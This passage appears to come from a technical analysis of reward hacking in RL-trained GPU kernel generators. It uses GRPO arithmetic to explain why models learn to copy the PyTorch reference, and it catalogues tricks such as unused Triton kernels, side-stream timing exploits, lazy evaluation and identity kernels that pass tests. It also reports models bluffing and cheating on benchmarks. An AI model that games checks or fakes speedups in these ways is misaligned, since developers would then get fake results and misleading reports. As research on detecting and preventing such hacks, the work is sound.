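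The sum also gives earlier turns credit for later copying. A first draft that fails to compile earns 0.81 if three copies follow it, almost as much as a single working kernel at 0.6x.

### Rewards with a maximum

Kevin's reward formula has no upper limit, so in theory a fast enough kernel can always make up for earlier failures. Other projects cap the reward, often to prevent a faulty timing from producing an enormous score. The cap also limits the reward for a rare success.

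Tehrani and colleagues at Makora use a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. An incorrect kernel earns 0, and a correct one earns

reward = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), where x = 1 + speedup − 1.8

The 1 is for correctness, and the 1.8 is an adjustable shift. Relative to TorchInductor, the baseline here, a correct kernel gets a reward of 0.45 at 0.6x speed, 0.55 at 1.0x, and 0.77 at 2.0x. Doubling the speed from 1.0x to 2.0x therefore adds only 0.22, less than half the reward at 1.0x.

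A kernel can earn at most 1, so if fewer than 55% of a model's kernels are correct, their average reward can't exceed that of an undetected fallback at TorchInductor's speed, however fast they run. Before training, GPT-5 was below this threshold, producing a correct kernel on 43.7% of Makora's KernelBench tasks in a single attempt. Training raised this to 77.0%, at which the correct kernels would need to run at about 1.7x to beat the fallback, but their geometric mean speed was 0.81x.

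These are averages over a test set, and success rates vary from task to task. Makora also gives a reward of 0 to any hack it detects, so the 0.55 applies only to hacks that its checks miss.

Using TorchInductor as the baseline lowers the reward for a plain copy of the reference. If TorchInductor runs a task 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch eager, a copy running in eager mode has a speedup of 0.67x and receives a reward of 0.47. But a copy can recover the difference if it passes the reference to `torch.compile`, the PyTorch function that invokes TorchInductor. On tasks where TorchInductor's overhead makes it slower than eager mode, a plain copy receives more than 0.55.

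A larger shift would put more weight on speed. With a shift of 3, a kernel at 1.0x would earn 0.27 and one at 2.0x would earn 0.50. Tehrani and colleagues acknowledge that their shift of 1.8 does not strongly favour speed, and give this as one reason why training raised correctness by 33 percentage points but increased the mean speed only from 0.73x to 0.81x. Their other reason is that the trained model solved more of the hard tasks, where large speedups are rare.

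Capping the reward for speedup can also make copying the reference more rewarding than trying to write a fast kernel. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 point for a correct Triton kernel and adds its speedup, up to a limit of 3. The paper describes copying the PyTorch reference as "an easy way to harvest reward". An undetected copy would earn 2 of a possible 4 points, 1 for correctness and 1 for matching the reference's speed. A model whose kernels are correct less than half the time would average fewer than 2 points, even if every correct kernel reached a 3x speedup.

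Copying is still rewarded when the speed bonus is removed at 1.0x. In *AMDKernelVault* (2026), a project that trains models to write kernels for AMD's chips, the speed term is zero at 1.0x, but the code still gets 0.4 for compiling and 1.0 for correctness. An undetected copy would therefore receive 1.4 of a possible 2.9. To remove the incentive to copy, the total reward for an answer at 1.0x has to be zero, as it is in some later designs.

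### Rewards for correctness alone

Some projects leave speed out of the reward. *AutoTriton* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to write Triton kernels. The reward is 1 if the code passes the tests and a rule-based check recognises it as Triton, and 0 otherwise.

The Triton check gives a reward of 0 to a plain copy of the reference. But Li and colleagues report that a model can pass the check by adding a Triton kernel that it never calls, a pattern that Makora named the Forgotten Kernel. If undetected, this fallback earns 1, the same as the best possible kernel. Genuine kernels earn p on average, so they can at best equal the fallback, and only if they are always correct.

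The next table compares the four formulas. All the numbers follow from the published rewards and assume that the harness doesn't detect the fallback.

| Reward | Genuine kernel at 0.6x | Fallback at 1.0x | Genuine kernel at 2.0x | Maximum | Success rate below which no speedup beats the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | None | None |
| Dr. Kernel | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 50% |
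| Makora | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 1.0 | 55% |
| AutoTriton | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |

Li and colleagues suggest that rewarding speed might discourage models from returning the reference. This would help when the model can already beat PyTorch, since a fast kernel would then earn more than the fallback. It could make the problem worse for a weaker model. A working kernel that runs at 0.6x PyTorch's speed earns as much as the fallback under a correctness-only reward, but 0.4 less under Kevin's formula.

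*TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested rewards that gave correctness a weight of β and speedup, capped at 2, a weight of 1 − β. A fallback at 1.0x would score 1 on both parts, so it would earn 1 whatever the weights. As β rises from 0 to 1, the maximum reward falls from 2 to 1. Even if every successful kernel earned that maximum, the success rate needed to match a fallback would rise from 50% to 100%.

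Woo and colleagues gave 0 to any answer that failed their checks for genuine Triton code, so their results mostly concern real kernels. With these checks in place, the weight on speed made little difference to how fast the kernels were. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with six values of β and gave each version ten tries at every Level 1 task. The share of tasks with a kernel at least as fast as PyTorch stayed between 29% and 35%, with no clear trend. The share with a kernel at least twice as fast was 15% when training rewarded only speedup and 12% when it rewarded only correctness, a difference of three tasks out of 100.

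## Why training finds and reinforces the fallback early

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces at least occasionally. A copy of the reference receives a reward of 1.3 under Kevin's formula, but that reward has no effect until the model writes a copy during training. This section therefore explains why a model writes its first fallbacks and why the training algorithm then makes them much more common.

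### Where the first copies come from

Kevin's prompt opens with the complete source code of the reference class. To copy it, the model only has to repeat a few lines and change the class name. Kevin's best published kernel for layer normalisation, by contrast, has about 60 lines of CUDA, in which hundreds of threads add up partial sums and wait for one another at the right moments. A mistake in any of those lines can reduce the reward to 0.

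The model has also seen far more PyTorch than CUDA. Baronio and colleagues put CUDA at less than 0.01% of The Stack, while Ouyang and colleagues gave a figure of 0.073%. Python is among the most common languages in public code, and many tutorials include try/except blocks and calls such as `torch.nn.ReLU()`. A model that can't reliably write a kernel can still write this kind of Python.

Nobody has published how often DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the small model in Kevin's early experiments, fell back to PyTorch before any training. But even a very low rate could have been enough for training to find the fallback. Kevin's single-turn recipe samples 16 responses to each of eight tasks per batch, for a total of 128. If the model copies the reference once in 100 responses, a batch has a 72% chance of containing at least one copy. If it copies once in 1,000, the chance is the same over ten batches,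 and the Kevin team's runs lasted 40 to 50.

Working kernels turn up by the same process, so a lot depends on which the model produces more often at the start.

### One copy among fifteen failures

Suppose that a model writes 16 responses to one task. Fifteen fail and earn 0, and one copies the reference and earns 1.3. GRPO's advantage formula then gives:

- mean reward: 1.3 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.081
- standard deviation: 1.3 × √15 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.315
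- advantage of the copy: (1.3 − 0.081) ÷ 0.315 ≈ 3.87
- advantage of each failure: (0 − 0.081) ÷ 0.315 ≈ −0.26

This is the largest advantage that any response in a group of 16 can have. It equals √15, and it doesn't depend on the size of the reward. If the copy earns r and everything else earns 0, the r cancels:

(r × 15/16) ÷ (r × √15/16) = √15 ≈ 3.87

Shrinking the correctness bonus therefore wouldn't help in such a group. Without the 0.3, the copy would earn 1.0 and its advantage would still be 3.87. The same is true if the copy earns 0.55, as in Makora's formula, or 0.01. Only a reward of exactly 0 changes the result, because then all the advantages are zero. (Some programs calculate the standard deviation with 15 in the denominator instead of 16. The advantage is then 3.75, again whatever the reward.)

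The size of the reward would matter if GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation. The copy's advantage would then be 1.3 − 0.081, or about 1.22. Removing the correctness bonus would lower it to 0.94, and a reward of 0.01 would give an advantage of less than 0.01.

Kevin's multi-turn training uses a larger group, comparing all 64 responses to a task from 16 trajectories of four turns each. If the only response to earn a reward were a copy of the reference in the first turn of one trajectory, its advantage would be √63, or about 7.9.

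Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies any rare success, whether or not it is a copy. A lone working kernel at 0.6x also gets an advantage of 3.87 if everything else in its group fails. But a weak model's rare successes are mostly copies if it copies more often than it writes a working kernel.

This is also why the risk is greatest early in training. In a group with one copy and 15 genuine attempts, the copy is the only success 86% of the time if each attempt has a 1% chance of working. That figure falls to 46% if the chance is 5%, 21% if it is 10%, and about 1% if it is 25%. A model that quickly learned to write kernels would soon leave the range in which copies are reinforced most strongly.

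Response length could add to the effect. In the GRPO formula that Baronio and colleagues print, the loss for each response is averaged over its tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time). With equal advantages, each token in a 1,000-token response gets eight times the weight of a token in an 8,000-token response. This favoured copies further if they came with shorter chains of thought than genuine kernels, but the team doesn't report the length of its hacked answers. It later divided by a constant instead of the token count, to delay the point in training at which the model started writing gibberish.

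### How copying spreads through the group

As the model copies the reference more often, training reinforces each copy less and penalizes each failure more. The table covers the case where every response is either a copy that runs at exactly 1.0x the reference's speed or a failure.

| Copies among 16 responses | Advantage of each copy | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
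| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | No failures |

Training mainly makes copying more likely while copies are rare, but once they are common, it mainly makes everything else less likely. For example, if a model copies in 15 of 16 attempts and tries to write a kernel in the other, that attempt gets an advantage of −3.87 if the kernel fails.

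A genuine kernel that works but is slower than PyTorch gets the same advantage of −3.87. At 0.6x it earns 0.9, while the 15 copies earn 1.3 each. Because the group contains only two different rewards, the lower one is as many standard deviations below the mean as a complete failure would be. The advantage is positive only if the kernel beats PyTorch. At 1.1x, for example, it earns 1.4 and its advantage is +3.87. A model that mostly copies could still return to writing genuine kernels, but it would have to write a fast one without first being rewarded for slower ones that work.

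If all 16 responses are copies, the advantages in the table are zero. In practice the measured speedups would differ slightly, say between 0.99x and 1.01x, because timings vary. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales these differences up to the same spread as the rewards in any other group, so the model would be training on timing noise.

### When some of the kernels work

Now suppose the model is better. Of its 16 responses, 11 fail, four are genuine kernels at 0.6x, and one is a copy. The mean reward is 0.306 and the standard deviation is 0.463.

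| Response | Number | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11 | 0 | −0.66 | −0.31 |
| Genuine kernel at 0.6x | 4 | 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.59 |
| Copy of the reference | 1 | 1.3 | 2.15 | 0.99 |

Training now reinforces the genuine kernels too. Their advantages total 5.13, more than twice the copy's 2.15. But each copy still gets a larger advantage than each kernel, so copying grows faster relative to how common it already is. The copy also lowers each kernel's advantage to 1.28, from the 1.73 it would have been if the copy had been a twelfth failure.

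In this group, cutting the correctness bonus would make matters worse. With no bonus, the kernels get a reward of 0.6 and the copy gets 1.0, so their advantages are 1.18 and 2.40. With a bonus of 1, their advantages are 1.37 and 1.88. The copy is faster than the kernels, but both are correct, so a larger bonus reduces the effect of speed on their advantages.

Adding up the advantages also understates how much the copy gains, because a copy looks much the same on every task. The four kernels may have little in common with each other and less with the kernels that other tasks require. Reinforcing the copy on a ReLU task probably makes it more likely on a convolution task too, but the details of a working ReLU kernel are of limited use there.

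### What the Kevin team observed

Baronio and colleagues explained in a May 2025 blog post that their small model could hardly solve any task, so a hacked kernel was "the only action with a positive advantage" and training reinforced it strongly. Their July paper adds that normalising the advantages makes this reinforcement disproportionate, because it divides them by the standard deviation.

The picture of 15 zeros may be too simple, because the team tried giving smaller models partial credit for code that compiled or ran. The blog post doesn't state how much credit they gave, or whether the runs with hacks were among these trials. If they were, many failed kernels earned some reward, and a copy wasn't necessarily the only response above the mean.

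It probably made little difference. Suppose that code which compiles and runs earns 0.2, that seven of the 15 failures get this far, and that the copy earns 1.5, including the 0.2 for compiling and running. The copy's advantage is 3.73, barely below the maximum, while the seven partial successes each have an advantage of 0.05. They are above the mean, but training reinforces them so weakly that the team's description is nearly right.

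Little published evidence supports this explanation. Baronio and colleagues report that hacking was frequent in experiments with smaller models, and that the 7B model "exhibited reward hacking" and "failed to learn" during training. They don't publish the share of hacked answers, the reward over time or the settings of the 7B runs. Their "early experiments" were early in the project, and they don't say at which training step the first hacks appeared. The claim that copying takes over early in a run therefore rests on the arithmetic above, not on a measurement.

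The failure to learn is consistent with the arithmetic, because a model that always copies the reference has no useful differences to learn from. A simpler explanation would also fit, which is that the 7B model was too weak to learn CUDA and would have failed even without hacks.

The team also didn't run a controlled comparison. It could have tested the explanation by training a weak and a strong model with the same tasks, reward and checks, then counting the fallbacks in each. It switched to QwQ-32B and tightened the format checks, and doesn't report how much each change contributed.

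The team also trained a model of intermediate size, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, on an easy subset of Level 1 tasks, where the gap between ability and difficulty should have been smaller. It doesn't mention hacking in that run. It reports instead that the reward soon stopped rising because the model overfitted to one level of difficulty and learned only a few optimisation techniques. This is only a hint that a smaller gap reduces hacking, because the team changed the model and the tasks at once and may have seen hacks it didn't mention.

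### The missing KL penalty

GRPO normally subtracts a penalty from the objective to keep the model close to the base model. The penalty is a coefficient times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the base model's. If the base model rarely copies the reference, a trained model that always copies it has a large KL divergence and is penalized for it.

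The Kevin recipe sets this coefficient to 0 so that the model can depart freely from the base model, which also removes a possible restraint on copying. To estimate how strong that restraint would have been, suppose that the base model copies in 1% of its responses and the trained model in all of them, and that the copies themselves look the same. The divergence is then the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. The team tried coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01, which would give penalties of about 0.005 and 0.046. Even the larger penalty would hardly matter in the group with one copy and 15 failures, where the copy's advantage is more than 4 above that of a failure.

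A much larger KL coefficient could suppress copying, but it would also suppress genuine kernels, because the penalty depends only on how far the model moves from its base model. A model that goes from writing correct kernels 1% of the time to writing them every time has moved at least as far as one that learns to copy. In the team's trials on QwQ-32B, the penalty slowed learning. It also failed to stop the model from producing repetitive nonsense, which was why they had added it.

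It is also unclear whether the 7B runs omitted the penalty. The coefficient of 0 comes from the QwQ-32B recipe, and the team hasn't published the setting for the smaller model. The missing penalty therefore contributed at most slightly to the early hacks, and may have had nothing to do with them.

### An experiment with the same trade-off

A later study, Bottman and Oblomkov's *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), provides some of the control that the Kevin experiments lack, though on different tasks. It used GRPO to train models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters on tasks where one answer is always rewarded and another is rewarded only if it is right. In one version, the model has to say whether a Python function contains a bug. The answer "correct" earns a fixed reward b without being checked. The answer "buggy" earns r, but only if the model also gives an input on which the function fails. On a buggy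 function, "correct" is a bluff that always earns the reward, as does an undetected copy of the reference.

If the model's honest attempts succeed with probability p, they earn p × r on average. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that honest attempts would survive training when p × r is greater than b and disappear when it is smaller. With Kevin's numbers, b is 1.3 and r is 0.3 plus the speedup, which gives the condition derived earlier from Kevin's reward formula.

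They tested the prediction in seven conditions, with logic puzzles, bug-finding and school mathematics. No run with p × r above b ended with the model bluffing on nearly everything. When p × r was well below b, runs collapsed quickly. One coding model recognised 66% of buggy functions before training and none after 30 steps at a ratio of 0.8. This could happen even when bluffing was rare at the start. One puzzle model answered honestly 99% of the time before training, but its honest answers almost disappeared at a ratio of 0.8.

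The most relevant comparison varies the model's ability and keeps the rewards fixed. With r at 1.39 times b, a model that succeeded in 66% of its attempts fell to 4% to 15% honest answers by step 40 and ended at 20% to 47%. Bottman and Oblomkov then raised the same model's success rate to 77% with extra training that rewarded only verified answers, and it ended with 78% to 82% honest answers in all three runs. Here greater ability did protect the model from an answer that is always rewarded. But the extra training had also made the model more settled on the puzzles where the unchecked answer is right, so ability may not explain the whole difference.

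Just below the threshold, bluffing became more common from the start, while the remaining attempts became more accurate with practice. Honesty recovered if the attempts improved enough before they died out. To check that practice was responsible, the researchers ran a control that rewarded attempts at random, at the model's original success rate. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, all nine random-reward runs collapsed. Of the nine runs with a real checker, five recovered and two were undecided.

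Weak kernel models start with a much lower ratio. A model whose kernels work 10% of the time and run at 0.6x the reference's speed has a ratio of 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.07. The recoveries in the puzzle experiments happened at ratios between about 0.9 and 1. If the comparison holds, a 7B model had almost no chance of learning CUDA before it settled into copying the reference.

The unchecked answer is correct for half of the puzzles and half of the functions, and training on those initially pushes the model towards bluffing on the rest. The kernel tasks have nothing equivalent. Another difference is that Bottman and Oblomkov left out normalisation, the division by the standard deviation. They calculate that including it would have helped honesty on one of their puzzle models, which succeeded in 77% of its attempts, because normalisation gives more weight to tasks on which the model almost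 always or almost never succeeds. For a kernel model that almost never succeeds, the extra weight should mostly fall on tasks where a copy wins. So the Kevin team is right to blame normalisation in its own case, but normalisation doesn't favour hacks in general.

The study also supports the idea that copying spreads from task to task. An update on one item shifted the choice between the two answers almost equally on all the others, as though the model had a single setting for it. A kernel model could plausibly have a similar setting for choosing between writing CUDA and using PyTorch, but this is a guess.

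### Do weaker or stronger models hack more?

Baronio and colleagues generalize from their observation, writing that reward hacking typically emerges when a task is too difficult for the model's capabilities. They support this by citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential list of research problems by Dario Amodei and colleagues.

The cited work doesn't contain this rule and, if anything, suggests the opposite. It predicts that reward hacking will become more common "as agents and environments increase in complexity", because a more complex agent has more strategies available and some of them will exploit the reward. It adds that relatively simple systems may not have the problem at all. It also says that an agent that has found an easy way to high reward won't be inclined to stop, which fits Kevin. That explains why copying persists, but not why weak models should be the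 ones to start.

Later evidence on capable models seems to contradict the rule. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses coding tasks whose tests conflict with the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the best performer on the original tasks, cheated on 54% of the conflicting tasks in the harder of the two test sets.

But no model can solve an impossible task, so a strong model's only advantage over a weak one on this benchmark is how well it can carry out a hack. The results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a model becomes able to solve the task.

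Experiments that vary the difficulty while holding the model fixed address that question more directly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty, with a hidden solution and a bug that the models could use to cheat. For most models and games, the rate of hacking rose steadily with difficulty. Each combination had only ten games, and the models weren't being trained at the time, but the trend is consistent with the Kevin team's rule.

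*Countdown-Code* (2026) found the opposite. Models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks cheated less often on LeetCode problems than on the easier HumanEval problems. The paper's explanation is that the hack itself was harder to carry out on the harder problems.

Copying the reference doesn't get harder as the task does. In KernelBench, copying a 3D convolution takes no more skill than copying a ReLU, but writing a kernel for the convolution takes far more skill than writing one for the ReLU. Harder tasks therefore make genuine work less rewarding compared with the fallback.

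Comparisons between models mix skill at hacking with the tendency to try it. *LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance* (July 2025) shows both in a small experiment with a quiz program that models could tamper with. OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat four times and succeeded twice, while the less capable o4-mini tried 23 times and succeeded three times. These numbers are far too small to establish that the stronger model tries less often or succeeds more often when it tries. Across all the models, the study found no clear trend with capability.

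Developers can also train the tendency away. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. *The Memory Trap* (2026) measures cheating by coding agents with and without notes from earlier sessions. Without notes, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 88% of its finished runs, compared with 60% for the newer Opus 4.8, 30% for Sonnet 5 and 22% for Fable 5. These models are finished products, so their cheating rates reflect what their developers did about cheating as well as how capable they are.

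Differences in how much skill hacks need may explain much of the disagreement. Copying the reference takes almost no skill. It substitutes for an ability the model lacks, so it becomes less attractive as the model gets better at the real task. Rewriting a test program or finding a bug in a timer does take skill, so more capable models find more of these hacks. Bottman and Oblomkov draw a similar contrast between their result, in which better models bluff less, and a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues, in which more capable agents exploited a flawed reward more.

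On this view, the Kevin team's rule holds for the plain fallback but is too broad for reward hacking in general. The rule also needs a more precise definition of the gap. An undetected copy of the PyTorch reference outscores any kernel slower than PyTorch, so the relevant gap is between the model's skill and that of the engineers who tuned PyTorch's kernels.

The partly custom answers that the team saw from stronger models fit this version of the rule. These models could write kernels for the simple operators, and they fell back to PyTorch only for the convolution, where PyTorch was hardest to beat.

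## How widely the fallback was seen, and whether it came first

If a weak model falls back to PyTorch because almost nothing else earns it a reward, the fallback should appear in many projects and before hacks that take more skill. The first prediction is well supported, although the largest published numbers include many answers that the prompt allowed. The second is harder to check because developers usually report which hacks they found, but not when each one started.

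### Scoring the same kernels with and without a verifier

Woo and colleagues give the most detailed count in *TritonRL*, released in October 2025 and published in revised form at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2026. They scored several models' Triton kernels on KernelBench with and without a verifier that examines the code.

Part of the verifier is a set of fixed rules. They look for a function marked `@triton.jit`, the line that tells Triton to compile it for the GPU. They also check that the program calls this function, and they flag reliance on PyTorch modules. A language model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, then reads the code and applies five further rules:

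1. Triton must do all the core computation.
2. The kernel must not merely copy its input, add zero or multiply by one.
3. The kernel must not leave out a required part of the computation.
4. The operation must be one where a custom kernel could plausibly improve performance.
5. The kernel must make use of the GPU's parallelism.

An answer can be invalid without being a fallback. It is a fallback if it breaks the first rule, or if it breaks the second by copying PyTorch's finished output. The third rule also excludes custom kernels that skip work without calling PyTorch, and the last two can exclude a genuine kernel that is pointless or badly written.

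The table gives the percentage of tasks for which at least one of ten answers was correct. KernelLLM is Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on pairs of PyTorch and Triton programs, with no reinforcement learning. AutoTriton was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct output and the presence of Triton code. TritonRL is Qwen3-8B trained first on a larger model's answers, then with reinforcement learning that gave no reward for invalid code. The last three rows show general-purpose models.

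| Model | Level 1, no verifier | Level 1, verifier | Level 2, no verifier | Level 2, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelLLM | 34 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| AutoTriton | 87 | 57 | 94 | 1 |
| TritonRL, taught by DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 78 | 77 | 23 |
| TritonRL, taught by GPT-OSS 120B, with varied input shapes | 88 | 88 | 37 | 28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | 23 | 56 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 | 69 | 79 | 14 |
| Claude 3.7 | 73 | 63 | 65 | 14 |

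On Level 1, the verifier removes 30 tasks from AutoTriton's score and 14 from KernelLLM's, but at most three from TritonRL's. Woo and colleagues conclude that AutoTriton had learned to satisfy a syntax check without writing working Triton code. Claude 3.7 had no such training and still loses ten tasks, so AutoTriton's training may not explain all 30 of its lost tasks.

On Level 2, AutoTriton falls from 94 tasks to one. General-purpose models also fall sharply, Qwen3-8B from 56 tasks to zero and DeepSeek-R1 from 79 to 14, so AutoTriton's drop doesn't by itself show that it cheats unusually often.

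Much of the Level 2 gap comes from a mismatch between the prompt and the verifier. Like KernelBench's usual prompt, this one allows partly custom answers, but the verifier requires Triton to do all the core computation. The verifier therefore rejects an answer that keeps PyTorch's convolution and uses Triton for the rest, even though that answer follows the prompt.

Even so, models rely heavily on PyTorch when they are allowed to. A model given ten attempts counts as valid on a task if any one answer is valid, so single-attempt results better indicate how often models fall back on PyTorch. On a single attempt, DeepSeek-R1's answer was valid on 83% of Level 1 tasks and 7% of Level 2 tasks. The figures were 79% and 16% for Claude 3.7, and 65% and 1% for AutoTriton.

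### How much of the gap is PyTorch

Woo and colleagues don't break down the rejected answers by rule, so the share that used PyTorch in place of a kernel has to be estimated. It is probably large on Level 2.

One clue to the fallback is that models without kernel training seem to do better on the harder level. Level 2 tasks combine several operations, so a complete set of custom kernels should be harder to write. Yet without the verifier, Qwen3-14B solves 77 tasks on Level 2 and only 35 on Level 1. With the verifier, it still solves 35 on Level 1 but only one on Level 2. The extra operations let the model write a kernel for an easy operation and leave the hard one to PyTorch, which raises its score without making it better at writing kernels.

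Some rejected answers may instead have skipped work that the tests didn't require. Some of KernelBench's original tasks allowed this. In one Level 2 pattern, a softmax followed a global mean, so every output was 1 and a kernel could pass by filling in ones. According to *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's blog post about repairs to the benchmark, METR's quality filters removed 43 tasks for problems such as constant or nearly constant outputs.

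Even if all 43 tasks that METR's filters caught had been on Level 2 and AutoTriton had exploited every one, 50 of the 93 tasks it lost would need another explanation. The filters may have missed some tasks, but skipped work could account for most of the gap only if they missed a great many.

Mistakes by the verifier are also too rare to explain it. Woo and colleagues compared its verdicts on 4,000 kernels with those of Claude Opus 4.5, which was not used in training, and found false-positive and false-negative rates of 2% each. Against human experts, the rates were 5% and 9%, but with only 22 kernels that amounts to one or two mistakes. These checks used Level 1 tasks, where the core operation is usually clear, so they provide less assurance about partly custom answers on Level 2.

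For Level 1, the ceiling of 43 tasks is no help, because AutoTriton lost only 30. The published examples show both kinds of invalid answer. One calls PyTorch's average pooling directly, beneath a comment that a custom kernel "would be needed (not provided here)". Another defines a Triton kernel that adds a bias to a 3D convolution. Its `forward` function ends like this:

```python
out = self.conv3d(x)                   # PyTorch's convolution
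if self.conv3d.bias is not None:       # false by default
    out = triton_add_bias(out, self.conv3d.bias)
return out
```

Woo and colleagues describe this as PyTorch doing the convolution and Triton doing a simple addition. But with the default settings, the layer has no bias to add, so the Triton kernel never runs. If the layer did have a bias, the answer would be wrong, because PyTorch's convolution would already have added it and the kernel would add it a second time.

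The task in a third invalid example is group normalisation, which rescales each group of values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The answer never calls PyTorch's version, but its Triton kernel only copies the input to the output. The copy could still pass KernelBench's comparison because the inputs come from a standard normal distribution by default. A group of 100,000 such values typically has a mean within about 0.003 of 0 and a standard deviation within about 0.002 of 1, so normalising it changes most values by less than the tolerance of 0.01.

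### Before and after training

Since general-purpose models already rely on PyTorch, the high fallback rate in AutoTriton's answers isn't enough to show that training caused it. Comparing AutoTriton with its base model, Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning, is more informative.

Before training, this model produced at least one valid answer on 49% of Level 2 tasks, compared with 11% for AutoTriton. But the base model produced a valid answer that compiled on only 12% of tasks, and one that was correct on 1%. Training replaced those failed attempts with answers that pass the output comparison on 94% of tasks, apparently mostly by relying on PyTorch. When Woo and colleagues trained the same base model with their own recipe, it produced a valid answer on 86% of Level 2 tasks and a correct one on 17%.

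This evidence is stronger than the Kevin team's for its 7B model because it includes a measurement before training. But it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the comparison also covers an earlier supervised stage in which AutoTriton was trained to imitate example answers.

KernelLLM shows that a model can learn the fallback by imitation alone, without being rewarded for it. Its training set, KernelBook, contains Triton programs generated by PyTorch's compiler, which often uses existing library kernels for the heaviest operations. In a KernelBook example that Woo and colleagues print, a library routine performs the convolution and the Triton kernel only adds the bias. A model that imitates such programs will tend to divide the work the same way. KernelLLM gained little from doing so, since its output was correct on only 4% of Level 2 tasks even without the verifier,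 and valid on only 3%.

A stricter reward did not eliminate the fallback either. The verifier rejects solutions to 54 Level 2 tasks from the version of TritonRL distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the same number as before reinforcement learning. Its reinforcement learning used only single-operation tasks, where a model can't as easily divide the work between PyTorch and Triton.

### CUDA-L1, where the reported hacks fake speed

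Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) report a different set of hacks in *CUDA-L1*. Their company, DeepReinforce, trained DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, on all 250 KernelBench tasks. The first hack listed in the paper's current version is running work on side streams. A CUDA stream is a queue of work for the GPU, and the benchmark timed only the main one. Of the 250 kernels, 82 moved their work to another stream and so appeared to finish sooner than they did.

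Lazy evaluation, which GitHub users found, is next on the list. The kernel returns a placeholder and delays the computation until something reads the result. If that happens after timing ends, the kernel looks extremely fast and its output is still correct.

The first version of the paper mentions neither hack. It reports that during initial training, the model reduced the tasks' dimensions and returned cached results from earlier runs. It also gives an average speedup of 17.7x, compared with 3.12x in the current version. The first results probably included side streams that the team overlooked.

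Fallbacks could also have been present, because the task didn't clearly rule them out. The prompt contains a request for an "improved CUDA kernel" but no rule against PyTorch operators. Its two restrictions are against caching and changing the task's dimensions, which are hacks the team had found during initial training. An answer written entirely in PyTorch would have counted as a success if its output was right, and as an optimisation if it was also faster.

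The supervised training offers a hint that such answers were common. In *CUDA-L1*, Li and colleagues asked six existing models for faster versions of the reference code and kept 2,105 answers that ran and gave the right output. They describe no check that these answers contained a custom kernel. After DeepSeek-V3 had trained on them, its successes rose from 99 tasks to 240, but most of its code was no faster than the reference:

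| Stage of training | Tasks solved, of 250 | Speedup at 25th percentile | Median speedup | Speedup at 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 before training | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0.96x |
| After supervised training | 240 | 0.96x | 1.00x | 1.00x |
| After training on its own successes | 247 | 1.00x | 1.10x | 1.48x |

After supervised training, the median and 75th percentile speedups are both 1.00x, so about a quarter of all tasks or more must have ended at almost exactly the reference's speed. Copies of the reference would produce this clustering, while the speeds of genuine kernels would usually vary more. However, the clustering could also arise without copying, because the team rounded speedups towards 1 in training and launch overhead hid real differences in speed on the smallest KernelBench tasks. The original ReLU task took only 0.013 milliseconds, according to the Stanford Scaling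 Intelligence Lab. The clustering therefore suggests copying, but only an inspection of the code could show whether it happened.

In the next stage, the model repeatedly generated code and trained on whatever succeeded, regardless of speed. The paper points out that this is a special case of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A reward for correctness alone would have reinforced any fallbacks the model had learned from the supervised data.

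CUDA-L1's model could already solve 247 of the 250 tasks when speed was added to the reward. The final reward was the speedup itself, so a copy of the PyTorch reference received 1.0. In a group of 16 with fifteen working kernels at 1.1x, the copy would have an advantage of −3.87, the lowest possible. The model could raise its reward only by writing kernels that ran faster than PyTorch or appeared to, so one would expect hacks that fake speed rather than copies of the reference.

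CUDA-L1 is weak evidence against the claim that fallbacks are common, since its developers had little reason to look for them. It is better evidence against the claim that fallbacks always come first. Supervised training may have made the model good enough that returning the PyTorch reference was no longer its best option.

### What other projects list

KernelBench's own developers put the fallback at the top of their list. In *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives four common patterns of reward hacking:

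- The model calls high-level operators and writes no real CUDA.
- The model writes a CUDA kernel but never calls it, and uses a simpler implementation or a high-level operator instead.
- The kernel does nothing, and the harness reads the reference's output from the same memory.
- Faulty synchronisation makes the running time look too short.

The first pattern is a fallback, and so is the second whenever PyTorch supplies the output. The lab doesn't give counts or say which pattern it saw first. The list also overlaps with other reports. The lab thanks Cognition AI, METR and several other groups for exposing the benchmark's weaknesses, and the memory problem is the one the Kevin team had to repair, so the list and Kevin are not fully independent observations.

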